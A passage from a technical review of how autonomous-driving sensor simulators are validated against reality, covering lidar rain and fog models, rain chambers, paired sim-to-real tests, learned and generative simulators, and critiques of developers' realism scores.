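Few rain models come with a direct comparison against the sensor they represent. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* (Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues, 2023) compares its model with the Blickfeld Cube 1. The model places virtual drops at random in the scene, checks which ones each beam hits, and uses Mie theory to calculate how they affect the light. It then simulates the arrival of individual photons, the detector, the amplifier and the software that picks out echoes.

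The team took the rain measurements at 16, 32, 66 and 98 mm/h in a large rainfall hall in Tsukuba, Japan, run by the disaster research institute NIED. It took the fog measurements at CARISSMA, a vehicle safety test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. The targets were dark plates up to 20 metres away. The detection rate is the number of points on the plate divided by the number in dry air. The false detection rate is the number of points in front of the plate divided by the same dry-air number. The table gives the average percentage difference between the virtual and real sensors.

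| Quantity | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Detection rate | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| False detection rate | 14.7% | 48.2% |

The rain figures for signal loss and signal-to-noise ratio apply when the program uses the drop sizes that a disdrometer recorded in the hall. With the Marshall–Palmer formula for natural rain, the errors roughly double, to 31.6 and 9.1 per cent. Engineers checking a model in a chamber therefore have to simulate the chamber's own drops. Simulating rain on the road requires different drop sizes, which the chamber test does not check.

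The 2.1 per cent error in the detection rate overstates how well the simulated lidar matches the real one. The tables in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* list 20 pairs of real and simulated rates, and in ten of them both sensors returned every point because the air was dry or the plate was close. In rain at 15 and 20 metres, the rates differed by 4.9 percentage points on average, with one sensor losing 14 per cent of its points and the other 9 per cent. The missing points matter most for software that has to find a pedestrian from a few points, and the simulated number of missing points is wrong by about a third to a half.

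Simulation and measurement agree least on false points in fog. Haider and colleagues did not measure the fog droplets and had trouble keeping the visibility constant. Distance errors were small, under 5 centimetres at 20 metres in rain of 98 mm/h and within the manufacturer's 2-centimetre tolerance in fog.

These tests are also evidence against Goodin's formula. A plate that reflects only 3 per cent of the light returned more than 80 per cent of its points at 20 metres in rain of 98 mm/h. By Goodin's formula, rain that heavy would reduce the plate's echo to 0.2 per cent of its strength in dry air. To detect so weak an echo, the lidar would need a dry-air range of about 460 metres for such a dark surface, but the longest range that makers state for any lidar in Jokela's tests is 200 metres.

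The comparison covers one sensor, and the team knew its scan pattern and signal processing in detail, which buyers of a lidar rarely do.

### Why artificial rain differs

Drops need several metres to reach their natural speed, but Cerema's nozzles are only about 2.1 metres above the floor. A 2-millimetre drop that starts from rest at that height passes a sensor 1 metre above the floor at about 4 metres per second, compared with about 6 metres per second in natural rain. At the same rain rate, the air therefore holds about 1.5 times as many drops, and α rises by the same factor.

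The nominal rain rate can also be wrong. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* cites measurements from the European project ROADVIEW at CARISSMA's outdoor track, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At Cerema, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h. A formula fitted to the nominal rates would underestimate the extinction that heavy rain causes.

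Rain from nozzles is uneven as well. The same paper measured one simulator at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area. At the "drizzle" setting, the average rain rate along five parallel lines, 60 centimetres apart, ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Moving a test dummy half a metre sideways could therefore change the rain rate more than changing the setting would. The researchers also scored how closely the sizes and speeds of the drops matched natural rain, with 1 as a perfect match. The two lines they recommend for tests scored 0.43 and 0.46.

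Outdoor sprinklers allow tests over longer distances, but only in lighter rain. In the tests by Raisuddin and colleagues on the CARISSMA track, the rain covered up to 112 metres at a nominal 10 mm/h, 56 metres at 25 mm/h and 28 metres at 50 mm/h. Even at the 10 mm/h setting, the measured rate fell below 2 mm/h beyond about 80 metres.

### Natural storms and recorded drives

Natural rain has the right drops, but researchers can't schedule or repeat it. Its rate changes during a recording, and rain gauges and disdrometers measure it at only one point. The common Parsivel disdrometer also misses drops smaller than 0.2 millimetres. Natural rain also rarely exceeds 25 mm/h, according to Goodin and colleagues, although Kutila and colleagues list 250 mm/h for a tropical cyclone on Réunion.

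The RainSense dataset, which *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* uses as its reference, comes closest to a controlled test in natural rain. It contains 728 groups of recordings of dummies 20 and 40 metres away, in rain of up to 20 mm/h.

Lidar recordings from ordinary drives in bad weather capture wet roads, wind, spray and real traffic, which chambers mostly lack. Raisuddin and colleagues list several such datasets with every point labelled, including real snowfall and spray. Developers can use them to check whether a simulator produces false points in realistic places and numbers, and whether perception software fails on the same kinds of scene in simulated and real data.

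These recordings rarely include a measured rain rate, so they can't be used to test a formula that relates extinction to rain rate. For their own road drives, Heinzler and colleagues had only the signal that sets the windscreen wiper speed to indicate rain. They trained software to recognise rain from lidar data alone, separately for the chamber and the road because the conditions differed so much. The overlap between its rain classifications and the true labels was 96 per cent in the chamber and 77 per cent on the road.

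A car's lidar might eventually measure how hard it is raining. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) tests a method for this in the NIED hall at 15, 30 and 50 mm/h, with a stationary and a moving car. If the method also works in natural rain, fleets could record the rain rate for every mile they drive in it.

### How far the measurements reach

| Measurements | Kind of rain | Highest rate | Distance |
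|---|---|---|---|
| RainSense | Natural | 20 mm/h | Dummies at 20 and 40 m |
| Raisuddin and colleagues | Outdoor sprinklers | 50 mm/h (nominal) | Rain over 28 m |
| Heinzler and colleagues | Cerema chamber | 55 mm/h | Car at 19 m |
| Haider and colleagues | NIED hall | 98 mm/h | Plates up to 20 m |
| Montalban and colleagues | Cerema chamber | 120 mm/h (nominal) | Panel at 23 m |

A simulator that models lidar in rain above 120 mm/h extrapolates beyond all of these measurements. Between 20 and 120 mm/h, it relies on measurements made in artificial rain.

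The short distances are a more serious limit, because the effect of an error in α grows with distance. If the true α for rain of 98 mm/h is 1.5 times the model's value, the real echo at 20 metres is 12 per cent weaker than the simulated one, a difference that is easy to mistake for noise. At 100 metres it is 48 per cent weaker. None of these tests combines heavy rain with a target 100 metres away, although a car at motorway speed needs to detect obstacles at such distances.

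## Paired tests: the same scene in simulation and in reality

Haider and colleagues compared a virtual lidar with a real one by aiming both at the same plates in the same rain. A paired test makes the same comparison for a whole traffic scene. Engineers record a real drive and rebuild it in the simulator, placing every vehicle where it was at each moment. They run the simulated sensor through this copy, called a digital twin, and compare its output with the recording. Because the road, the traffic and the route are the same, any difference should come from the simulator.

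Without paired scenes, it is hard to separate errors in the simulator from differences in content. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which car detectors trained on scenes from the simulator CARLA scored up to 87 out of 100 on CARLA data but no more than 19 on real KITTI recordings. The gap could come from unrealistic simulated lidar data or from differences between the streets and cars in CARLA and those in KITTI.

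To remove this ambiguity, Huch and colleagues used recordings from a 2022 competition for driverless race cars in Las Vegas. GPS receivers had logged each car's position 20 times a second, so the team could replay the races in a simulator and compute what the lidars would have measured. This gave 32,951 pairs of real and simulated point clouds. However, the GPS and the lidar did not run in sync, and in one frame the recorded position of a car was about 0.8 metres off. Such reconstruction errors are easy to mistake for errors in the sensor model.

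A paired test can compare the raw sensor data, the objects that the perception software detects, or how the whole vehicle drives. Each of these comparisons reveals more about safety than the one before, but makes it harder to find which part of the simulator caused a difference.

### Raw sensor data

*Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that the most common way to check a sensor model is to compare its output with real data by eye. An engineer can spot a missing wall this way, but can't tell whether a pedestrian 80 metres away has the right number of lidar points.

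Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, count those points. In their test, a pedestrian or a car moved away at walking speed from a parked vehicle with a lidar on its roof, once in reality and once in CARLA. For each metre of distance, the method takes the average number of points on the object in the real data, r, and in the simulated data, s. The score is

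similarity = 1 − average of |s − r| / r

with a minimum of zero. A score of 0.7 means that the simulated counts are off by 30 per cent on average.

The team first set up CARLA's lidar from the real sensor's data sheet, with 128 beams covering 40 degrees vertically. CARLA spaces beams evenly, here about 0.3 degrees apart, but the real sensor concentrates 104 of its beams in the 10 degrees around the horizon, about 0.1 degrees apart. At 100 metres, the simulated beams would cross an adult in about three rows and the real ones in about ten. The similarity scores were only 0.21 for the pedestrian and 0.27 for the car. They rose to 0.56 and 0.71 after the team changed CARLA's source code to give every beam its true angle.

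A third version, which kept only the 104 beams near the horizon, also scored 0.56 for the pedestrian, despite a serious flaw at short range. Its lowest beam points 6.5 degrees downwards. If the lidar is 1.9 metres above the road, that beam is 1.3 metres above the road when it reaches a pedestrian 5 metres away, so it passes over any child shorter than that. This barely affects the score because every metre of distance counts equally, and the few metres nearest the car are a small part of the range. Degenstein and colleagues analysed one selected run per setting and present the method as an early check for gross mismatches. Whether a score is good enough depends on the intended use.

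Other measures compare whole point clouds. The Chamfer distance adds up how far each point is from its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. The earth mover's distance is the least total movement that would turn one cloud into the other. Huch and colleagues used both to judge two changes to their simulated lidar, adding a random error of about 2 centimetres to each distance and deleting 20 per cent of the points at random. Deleting points brought the simulated clouds 2 per cent closer to the real ones by the Chamfer distance, but took them 0.01 per cent further away by the earth mover's distance. The random error improved both measures by less than 0.3 per cent. Neither measure is much help in choosing between sensor models, because the differences are so small and deleting points improved one measure but worsened the other.

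Both measures also leave out the scatter of a real sensor, which gives slightly different values each time it measures the same thing. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed the double validation metric to compare the distributions of repeated measurements. The metric uses two curves, one for the real measurements and one for the simulated ones, that show the share of measurements at or below each value. The area between the curves measures how far apart the distributions are. The metric splits this disagreement into the bias, which is the difference between the means, and the area that remains after shifting one curve to remove the bias.

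Suppose a real lidar measures a wall at 20.00, 20.02 and 20.04 metres, and the simulated one reports 20.05 metres every time. The bias is 3 centimetres. Shifting the simulated values to 20.02 leaves an area of 1.3 centimetres between the two cumulative distributions, which comes from the scatter the model lacks. An engineer can correct the bias with a fixed offset, but the missing scatter requires a better noise model.

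Real measurements vary between repetitions, which limits how strict such a test can be. *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models* points out that scenes with several moving objects are difficult to repeat exactly, and that engineers have little experience stating requirements for sensor models, unlike for vehicle dynamics models. If two real recordings of the same manoeuvre differ by 5 centimetres, any model will be at least 2.5 centimetres off one of them. *Making Automotive Radar Sensor Validation Measurements Comparable* (2023) therefore applies the double validation metric to differences between radar measurements, and Elster (2024) uses radar measurements to derive acceptance criteria for radar models.

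### Detected objects

Huch and colleagues trained two detectors on the real race recordings and ran each on the real and simulated versions of the same scenes. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the detected box and the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total volume the two boxes covered.

One detector, PointRCNN, scored 52 out of 100 on the real data and 63 on the simulated data, where cars had more points and less scatter. Adding the 2-centimetre random error to the simulated distances lowered the simulated score to 52, equal to the real one. The other detector, PointPillars, scored 41 on the real data and 21 on the simulated data. When the required overlap was 50 per cent, its two scores were almost equal, at about 69. PointPillars therefore found the simulated cars about as well as the real ones but placed its boxes around them less accurately.

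The same simulated lidar made one detector look better than it was and the other look worse. A developer who replaces the detector therefore cannot assume that the simulator's earlier validation still holds.

Labelling errors affect the real scores. The race cars are 4.9 metres long, so a detected box 0.86 metres too far forward fails the 70 per cent test. If the label is 0.8 metres off, an almost perfect detection can fail. Part of the difference between simulated and real scores may therefore come from labelling errors.

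A detector can also get the same average score in simulation and in reality while finding different cars. If it misses 10 of 100 cars in reality and a different 10 in simulation, it finds 90 per cent both times but gives different results for 20 cars. Manivasagam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by treating detections on real lidar data as the correct answers and scoring detections on simulated data against them. One improved version of their simulator had a larger gap between real and simulated average scores than the original (5.6 points against 4.7), but detections on its data matched those on real data better for individual vehicles (0.83 against 0.77).

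The recordings were twenty 20-second clips from a highway in California. Because the team had the real point cloud for every scene, it could also use real data to correct the simulated one, one effect at a time, and see how much a better model of that effect could improve the simulation. The table gives the agreement between detections, where 1 means identical, and the distance between the positions the software planned for five seconds ahead.

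| Simulated lidar | Detection agreement | Distance between plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| Other vehicles frozen during each sweep | 0.49 | 4.62 m |
| Vehicles from commercial 3D models | 0.68 | 3.41 m |
| Evenly spaced beams | 0.73 | 3.35 m |
| Points that the real lidar lost deleted | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
| Real second and later echoes added | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
| Simulated distances replaced by real ones | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
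| Distances replaced and lost points deleted | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

Freezing other vehicles during the sweep lowered the agreement most. Correcting the distances helped most, because it repaired errors in the shapes of vehicles and in materials such as window glass, which real pulses pass through into the car. Evenly spaced beams, which had badly worsened the point-density score in CARLA, lowered the agreement by only 0.04. The two studies used different sensors, so the comparison is rough, but a large error in the raw data can evidently have a small effect on what the software detects.

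In the 2023 experiment, deleting exactly the points that the real lidar had lost made agreement slightly worse unless the distances were also correct. No neural network could choose the points more accurately. In the 2020 paper on *LiDARsim*, a network that learned which points to delete had improved detectors trained on simulated data, and Manivasagam and colleagues wrote that their simulator had "a very small domain gap". A change that makes simulated data better for training can therefore make no difference to testing, or make it slightly worse.

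Even with the best version in the table, the plans were 0.92 metres apart on average. This average does not separate differences along the lane, where 0.92 metres is a thirtieth of a second of driving at motorway speed, from sideways differences, where it is a quarter of a lane.

The study used replay, which kept the other vehicles' behaviour identical but could not show whether a small difference in one plan would grow or disappear over the following seconds. The study did not test rain or fog.

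### The whole vehicle on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a complete vehicle in simulation and in reality. They scanned part of a test site in California to build a digital twin, then ran the Apollo driving software in the twin and in a real Lincoln. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted.

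A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. This happened in 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated runs, each with a different combination of the three settings. The team picked seven combinations to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe.

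| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The track tests confirmed the simulated outcome in 19 of 23 runs. Searching in simulation also saved a lot of track time. Eight people spent half a day preparing the track and another half day on about 25 runs. At that rate, trying all 1,294 combinations there would have taken about 50 days.

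The worrying result is the one run that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track. If the 15 runs were independent, this result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 32 per cent. The runs also came from only five combinations, three of them deliberately chosen near the boundary, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate in ordinary driving.

Simulation and track tests can also give the same verdict when their measured distances differ widely. In one of the clearly safe combinations, the closest distance was 5.45 metres in simulation and 2.79 metres in one track run. With a threshold of 3 metres instead of 2.5, that run would have failed too. In the run where the verdict changed, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track.

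Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's logs to find out why six track runs were unsafe. In four, the planning software was at fault, typically because it switched between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead. In another, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Perception failed in only one run, when Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second and the car edged forward into it, causing the only collision. A simulator without sensor models could in principle have revealed the planning and prediction faults, but not the perception failure.

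### Results that change from run to run

Even on the track, results varied between runs of the same test. In one combination, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Staff started the dummy by hand after a countdown, which explains part of this variation.

Simulated runs also varied. Fremont and colleagues re-simulated several track runs five times each with identical settings, and the car took a slightly different path each time. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. The largest deviation between two paths, measured in metres or seconds, averaged 1 to 4 among simulated runs and 5 to 11 between simulated and real runs. The team concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough on its own to support guarantees about the real car.

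This variation makes it harder to judge a simulator from single pairs of runs. If a simulator were perfect and a scenario ended unsafely half the time both in simulation and in reality, one simulated run and one real run would still disagree half the time. One of the combinations that had failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs. The three apparent false alarms in the table could have occurred even with a perfect simulator, because the team chose its track tests from a single simulated run of each combination.

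Engineers can solve this by repeating the test both in simulation and on the track and comparing failure rates, but this takes a lot of track time. To distinguish a failure rate of 50 per cent from one of 30 per cent reliably, they would need about 90 runs in each setting. At 25 runs a day, that is almost four days on the track for a single scenario.

### Where the field stands

In their October 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 132 of 235 studies compare simulation directly with matching real data. Only nine measure at least three of sensor output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and only three measure all four. They could not determine how many studies trace a sensor error to a changed test verdict. Weather is a particular gap, since only three studies used a chamber with artificial rain, fog or spray.

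Some recent work combines simulators, for instance by running the same test in two of them and merging the predictions, or by searching for failures that occur in both. This can filter out faults peculiar to one simulator. But two simulators that both leave out glare can agree and still be wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with physical tests.

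They call for shared collections of paired runs that report all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts, as in the table for Fremont's study, and that separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. A single agreement rate can be high simply because most scenarios are easy. If 95 per cent of scenarios are safe in reality, a simulator that passes every scenario has an agreement rate of 95 per cent but detects no failures.

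### How much fidelity is enough

The fidelity a simulator needs depends on what engineers use it for. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four uses: finding failures, comparing software versions, deciding whether a version passes, and estimating the risk on real roads. A simulator for finding failures can be fairly crude, since engineers can check each suspected fault on a track and a false alarm mainly wastes their time. When they compare two versions, an error that affects both equally cancels out. It may not cancel if the new version has a different detector, as the results for PointRCNN and PointPillars suggest. To decide whether a version passes, engineers need a simulator that is accurate near the pass threshold. Estimating risk is the most demanding use, because the simulator must reproduce the rate of failures as well as the kinds.

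A realistic appearance is a poor guide for any of these purposes. When Manivasagam and colleagues replaced the rougher vehicle shapes reconstructed from lidar recordings with more than 120 purchased 3D models that look good on a screen, detection agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.68. Removing everything in the background except the road brought the plans slightly closer together, from 3.22 to 3.13 metres, although the scene must have looked much less realistic. Small timing errors cannot be seen in a picture but can change the result. If the simulated sensor delivers its data 0.1 seconds too early, a car at 50 km/h starts braking 1.4 metres sooner, which may be enough to avoid a pedestrian it would hit in reality.

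Paired tests validate a simulator only for the conditions they compare. Fremont's twin covers one right turn at a site where speeds stay below 30 mph, and the tests do not show whether its errors would be the same at 60 mph or in fog. Four levels each of speed, distance, rain, light and clothing give 1,024 combinations, of which 300 paired tests can cover at most 29 per cent. For the rest, engineers have to argue that the simulator behaves smoothly between the tested conditions. That is reasonable for the gradual loss of a lidar echo with distance, but less convincing where behaviour changes abruptly, for example when a pedestrian's echo drops below the detection threshold.

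The evidence can also go out of date. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that retraining the driving software, replacing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle can change which errors matter. They recommend studying which comparisons remain valid after a change, because repeating them all every time would be too slow.

### What 300 matching tests can prove

Suppose a developer runs 300 paired tests, chosen at random from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, and the simulated and real verdicts match every time. The zero-failure formula used for road miles then gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of disagreement is below about 1 per cent.

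That would be an excellent result compared with the published studies, and 300 runs would take Fremont's team about 12 days. But if the developer then ran a million simulated emergencies without a crash, up to 10,000 could still have ended badly in reality.

Claims about deaths require far more paired tests. In the US, human drivers cause about one death per 92 million miles. If, for illustration, a vehicle meets an emergency once every 1,000 miles, it meets 92,000 in that distance. To show directly that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than one emergency in 92,000, the developer would need about 276,000 paired tests without a disagreement, which would take 30 years at 25 runs a day. If each test represented one ordinary mile instead, the developer would need about 275 million tests, the same as the failure-free road mileage that simulation was supposed to replace.

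Better statistical methods help only with outcomes that occur in the paired tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe Sim2Val, which uses a standard technique called control variates to correct the results of many simulated tests with a few real ones. If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, for example in how hard the car brakes, the technique can reduce the number of real tests needed to about a fifth. Track tests don't produce deaths, so this correlation can't be calculated for deaths.

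An error in the simulator need not lead to a death. Many errors make the simulated sensor perform worse than the real one, and many others are too brief to change how the car drives. Even when the real car fails a test that the simulated car passed, it may only have come too close to a pedestrian without hitting them.

By a rough calculation, a simulator with a disagreement rate of 1 per cent could miss up to 920 failures in 92,000 emergencies. For the vehicle to match the human death rate, at most one of those 920 can be fatal. Human drivers have about one death per 174 reported crashes, so if all 920 missed failures became crashes of ordinary severity, they would cause about five deaths. At that severity, the vehicle can match human drivers only if fewer than about one in five missed failures ends in a crash. In Fremont's tests, one of the six unsafe track runs ended in contact.

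So the reply could be right, but the margin is small and the evidence is weak. Six runs are too few to establish a rate, and if emergencies happened every 100 miles instead of every 1,000, the limit on fatal failures would be ten times stricter. Crashes caused by a missed detection may also be worse than average, because the car does not brake before impact. And 300 tests without a disagreement contain no hidden failures, so they can't be used to estimate how many hidden failures would be harmless.

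The reply also holds only if errors are spread evenly over the miles. If heavy rain accounts for 2 per cent of driving, only about six of 300 randomly chosen tests will be in heavy rain. Six matching results are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 39 per cent. Heavy rain also reduces visibility and lengthens stopping distances, so the simulator is least tested in conditions where its errors are among the most likely to matter. A developer can run more of the paired tests in rain, but that leaves fewer for night driving, glare and spray.

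Engineers can also make the simulated sensor worse than the real one, for instance by shortening its range, so that a pass in simulation is more likely to mean a pass in reality. This works when a worse sensor always leads to worse driving, but that isn't guaranteed. For example, a lidar model with too many false points can make the car brake for a raindrop just before a pedestrian steps out, so the car passes a test it would have failed with a better sensor. Paired tests can reveal such cases if engineers compare why the car braked as well as whether it passed.

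## Simulators learned from recorded driving

In the paired tests by Manivasagam and colleagues, correcting the shapes and materials of simulated objects helped more than any other single change. Learned simulators are meant to get both right by fitting a neural model directly to camera and lidar recordings. One method, reconstruction, turns a recorded drive into a scene that a simulated car can drive through again. The other, generation, trains a neural network on thousands of hours of driving so that it can produce new camera images and lidar data on request.

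### Rebuilding a recorded drive

A neural radiance field is a neural network that gives the opacity and colour of any point in a scene. To compute a pixel, the simulator follows a ray from the camera, samples points along it and blends their colours. If the points have opacities a₁, a₂ and so on, counted from the camera, the weight of point i is

wᵢ = aᵢ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aᵢ₋₁)

For lidar, the simulator blends the points' distances instead of their colours. Training adjusts the network until the computed images and distances match the recorded ones.

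Blending can put a lidar point in empty air. Suppose a ray grazes the edge of a van 20 metres away, where the network has learned an opacity of 60 per cent, and then meets a solid wall at 30 metres. The weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the average distance is 24 metres, where there is nothing. *SplatAD* (2024) uses the median distance, here 20 metres, and reports that this is important for realistic point clouds.

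At Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless lorries, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) built UniSim, a closed-loop simulator learned from recorded driving. It models the background and each moving vehicle separately, so engineers can remove a car or make it swerve. A second network that has learned typical vehicle shapes fills in the sides that no sensor recorded. On the recorded route, simulated lidar distances were typically off by 10 centimetres.

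A newer technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a large number of soft-edged ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, opacity and colour. A graphics card projects these onto an image much faster than it samples points along every ray. SplatAD uses the technique to simulate cameras and lidar. Its point clouds match those of NeuRAD, an accurate simulator based on radiance fields, and it runs up to 18 times faster.

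In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several of these simulators on lidar sweeps left out of training. The median error was about 20 centimetres for NeuRAD, 9 for SplatAD and 8 for their own simulator. The root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 7.5, 3.8 and 2.9 metres respectively. The gap between the two measures means that most points are nearly right and a few are badly wrong. For SplatAD, an error of 37 metres in one point out of a hundred would be enough to explain the root-mean-square error.

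These simulators also learn which beams return nothing. AETHER's network predicts this from the distance, the angle of the surface, the identity of the laser and features learned for the surface, and it is right for 97 per cent of beams. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if a tenth of beams return nothing, a simulator that never dropped a point would be right for 90 per cent of them.

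### Leaving the recorded path

A reconstruction is reliable only near where the sensors have been. In an emergency, an automated vehicle may swerve or change lanes and leave that area.

Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, measured the effect using real images from streets that cars had driven more than once. They reconstructed each street from drives in one lane and compared the results with photographs taken from another. A standard measure of image quality fell on average from 20.7 to 15.6 decibels, so the squared error per pixel roughly tripled. A method that filled the gaps with an image-generating model did no better on lane changes but helped greatly when the camera only turned.

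A simulator used for testing should produce images in which the driving software finds the same objects as in real ones. Li and colleagues ran the object detector of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, on real images and on images from several simulators. The table gives its detection scores out of 100.

| Images | On the recorded path | 3 metres to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 38.0 | – |
| UniSim (re-implemented by Li and colleagues) | 10.7 | 9.1 |
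| NeuroNCAP (based on NeuRAD) | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| HUGSIM (Gaussian splatting) | 24.1 | 19.7 |
| AETHER | 26.5 | 24.2 |

Even AETHER lost 30 per cent of the score while the car was still on the recorded path. Yang and colleagues had reported almost no loss for UniSim. Their detector scored 40.9 on real images, 40.2 on simulated ones and 37.0 after a sideways shift of 2 metres. They used different recordings and a different detector, and the re-implementation may be weaker than the original. Results for the same kind of simulator can evidently range from nearly perfect to very poor, depending on the test.

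AETHER marks a moment of a simulated drive as trusted only if the car is within a set sideways distance of the recorded path and points within 10 degrees of the recorded direction. Engineers set the distance by checking how far the detection score falls as the car moves away from the path. They can then discard crashes that happened where the simulated images were unreliable. But the method measures the fall from the score on the recorded path, not from the score on real images. Three metres to the side, AETHER keeps 91 per cent of the recorded-path score but only 64 per cent of the real-image score, so a trusted moment can still represent reality poorly.

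If other road users simply repeat the recording, a car behind will drive into an automated vehicle that brakes earlier than the original driver did. Li and colleagues found that simulations with replayed traffic overestimate total collisions but underestimate those the automated vehicle causes.

### Generating the scene

A generative world model can simulate a place without a recording of it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that generates camera images. A conventional simulator tracks the lanes and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It draws these as lines and boxes for the world model, which also receives the most recent images and a text description of the weather and lighting. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into the next images. The driving software reacts to these images, the simulator moves the car, and the cycle repeats.

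The four-camera version generates 16 images per camera at a time. Its training videos run at 30 images per second, so each batch covers about half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. If the software decides to brake partway through a batch, the images cannot show the effect until the next one.

Waymo announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, on 6 February 2026. Its basis is Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Further training taught it to produce lidar data for Waymo's sensors as well as camera images. Engineers control it in three ways:

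- Driving actions show what would have happened if the car had taken another route or had not yielded.
- Scene layouts set the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Text changes the time of day or the weather, or describes an entirely new scene.

Waymo has shown its model simulating a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data as a Waymo car would record them. According to Waymo, its simulations stay realistic on routes where reconstructions break down. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

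NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) presents two models that generate camera and lidar data together, a slow one for producing recordings and a fast one for closed-loop use. NVIDIA tested whether the generated video matched the specified layout by comparing each box in the layout with the objects in the video. For the fast model, the F1 score was 0.85 for vehicles but only 0.39 for pedestrians and 0.43 for cyclists. The checking software may account for some of the shortfall.

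If the simulator leaves a pedestrian out of the images it generates, the software receives images of an empty road while the simulator records a person there, and the resulting crash is not evidence about the software. A pedestrian who appears only in the images causes needless braking.

Simulated lidar has the same weakness. Among objects that returned at least 30 points to the real sensor, 18 per cent had fewer than 10 in the fast model's data. The shapes of moving vehicles also changed 3.6 times as much between sweeps as in the real data.

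Human reviewers rated the videos from 1 to 3. A video received a 1 if it had severe flaws or showed anything physically impossible, even briefly. The fast model averaged 1.39, so at least 61 per cent of its videos received a 1. NVIDIA states that using the models to test driving software requires separate closed-loop validation.

### Realism scores from developers

Some developers have compared driving in their simulators with driving on the road. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7 per cent for Waabi's simulator, Waabi World. Raquel Urtasun is the company's founder. Waabi recreates a real drive, lets the software drive the virtual lorry from the same starting point and compares the two paths:

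realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

Each run lasts about 20 seconds, according to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. Urtasun says the score means an error of 10 centimetres for every 30 metres of travel.

If the score measures the gap between the real and simulated lorries relative to the distance travelled, as that explanation suggests, high scores are easy to get in motorway driving. At 30 metres per second, a lorry covers 600 metres in 20 seconds. If the real lorry changes lanes and the simulated one stays in its lane at the same speed, they end 3.7 metres apart, or 0.6 per cent of that distance. The simulator would still score about 99.4 at the end of the run, despite missing the whole manoeuvre. Waabi's five published examples are all lane changes or merges, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8, and none is an emergency. Jamie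 Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, called the match strong but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi tested only whether its world model ranks versions of the driving software correctly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the ranking of six versions matched road tests, with a correlation of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. With only six versions, the 95 per cent interval for the lane-change correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. A correlation also cannot confirm a failure rate, because it would be perfect even if the simulator showed exactly a tenth of the real failures for every version.

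### Rain on request

A reconstruction reproduces the weather of the recording and has no setting for rain. AETHER's formula for missing lidar points has no input for weather. To keep noise out of the model, UniSim's training leaves out the 5 per cent of beams with the largest distance errors in each batch. This makes rain harder to learn, because a false point from a raindrop is that kind of error. Yang and colleagues leave weather to future work.

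A world model will generate a rainy street when prompted. In NVIDIA's human evaluation, the weather in the fast model's videos matched the prompt 81 per cent of the time. But reviewers judged how the rain looked, and realistic-looking rain does not ensure that the simulated lidar loses the same points it would lose in real rain.

NVIDIA tested this with the slower model. Engineers took one motorway scene, changed only the sentence about the weather and generated three runs for each of ten conditions. The table shows six of the conditions.

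| Weather in the prompt | Share of beams with a return | Change from sunny | Mean intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.587 | – | 0.128 |
| Drizzle | 0.480 | −18% | 0.097 |
| Rain | 0.434 | −26% | 0.078 |
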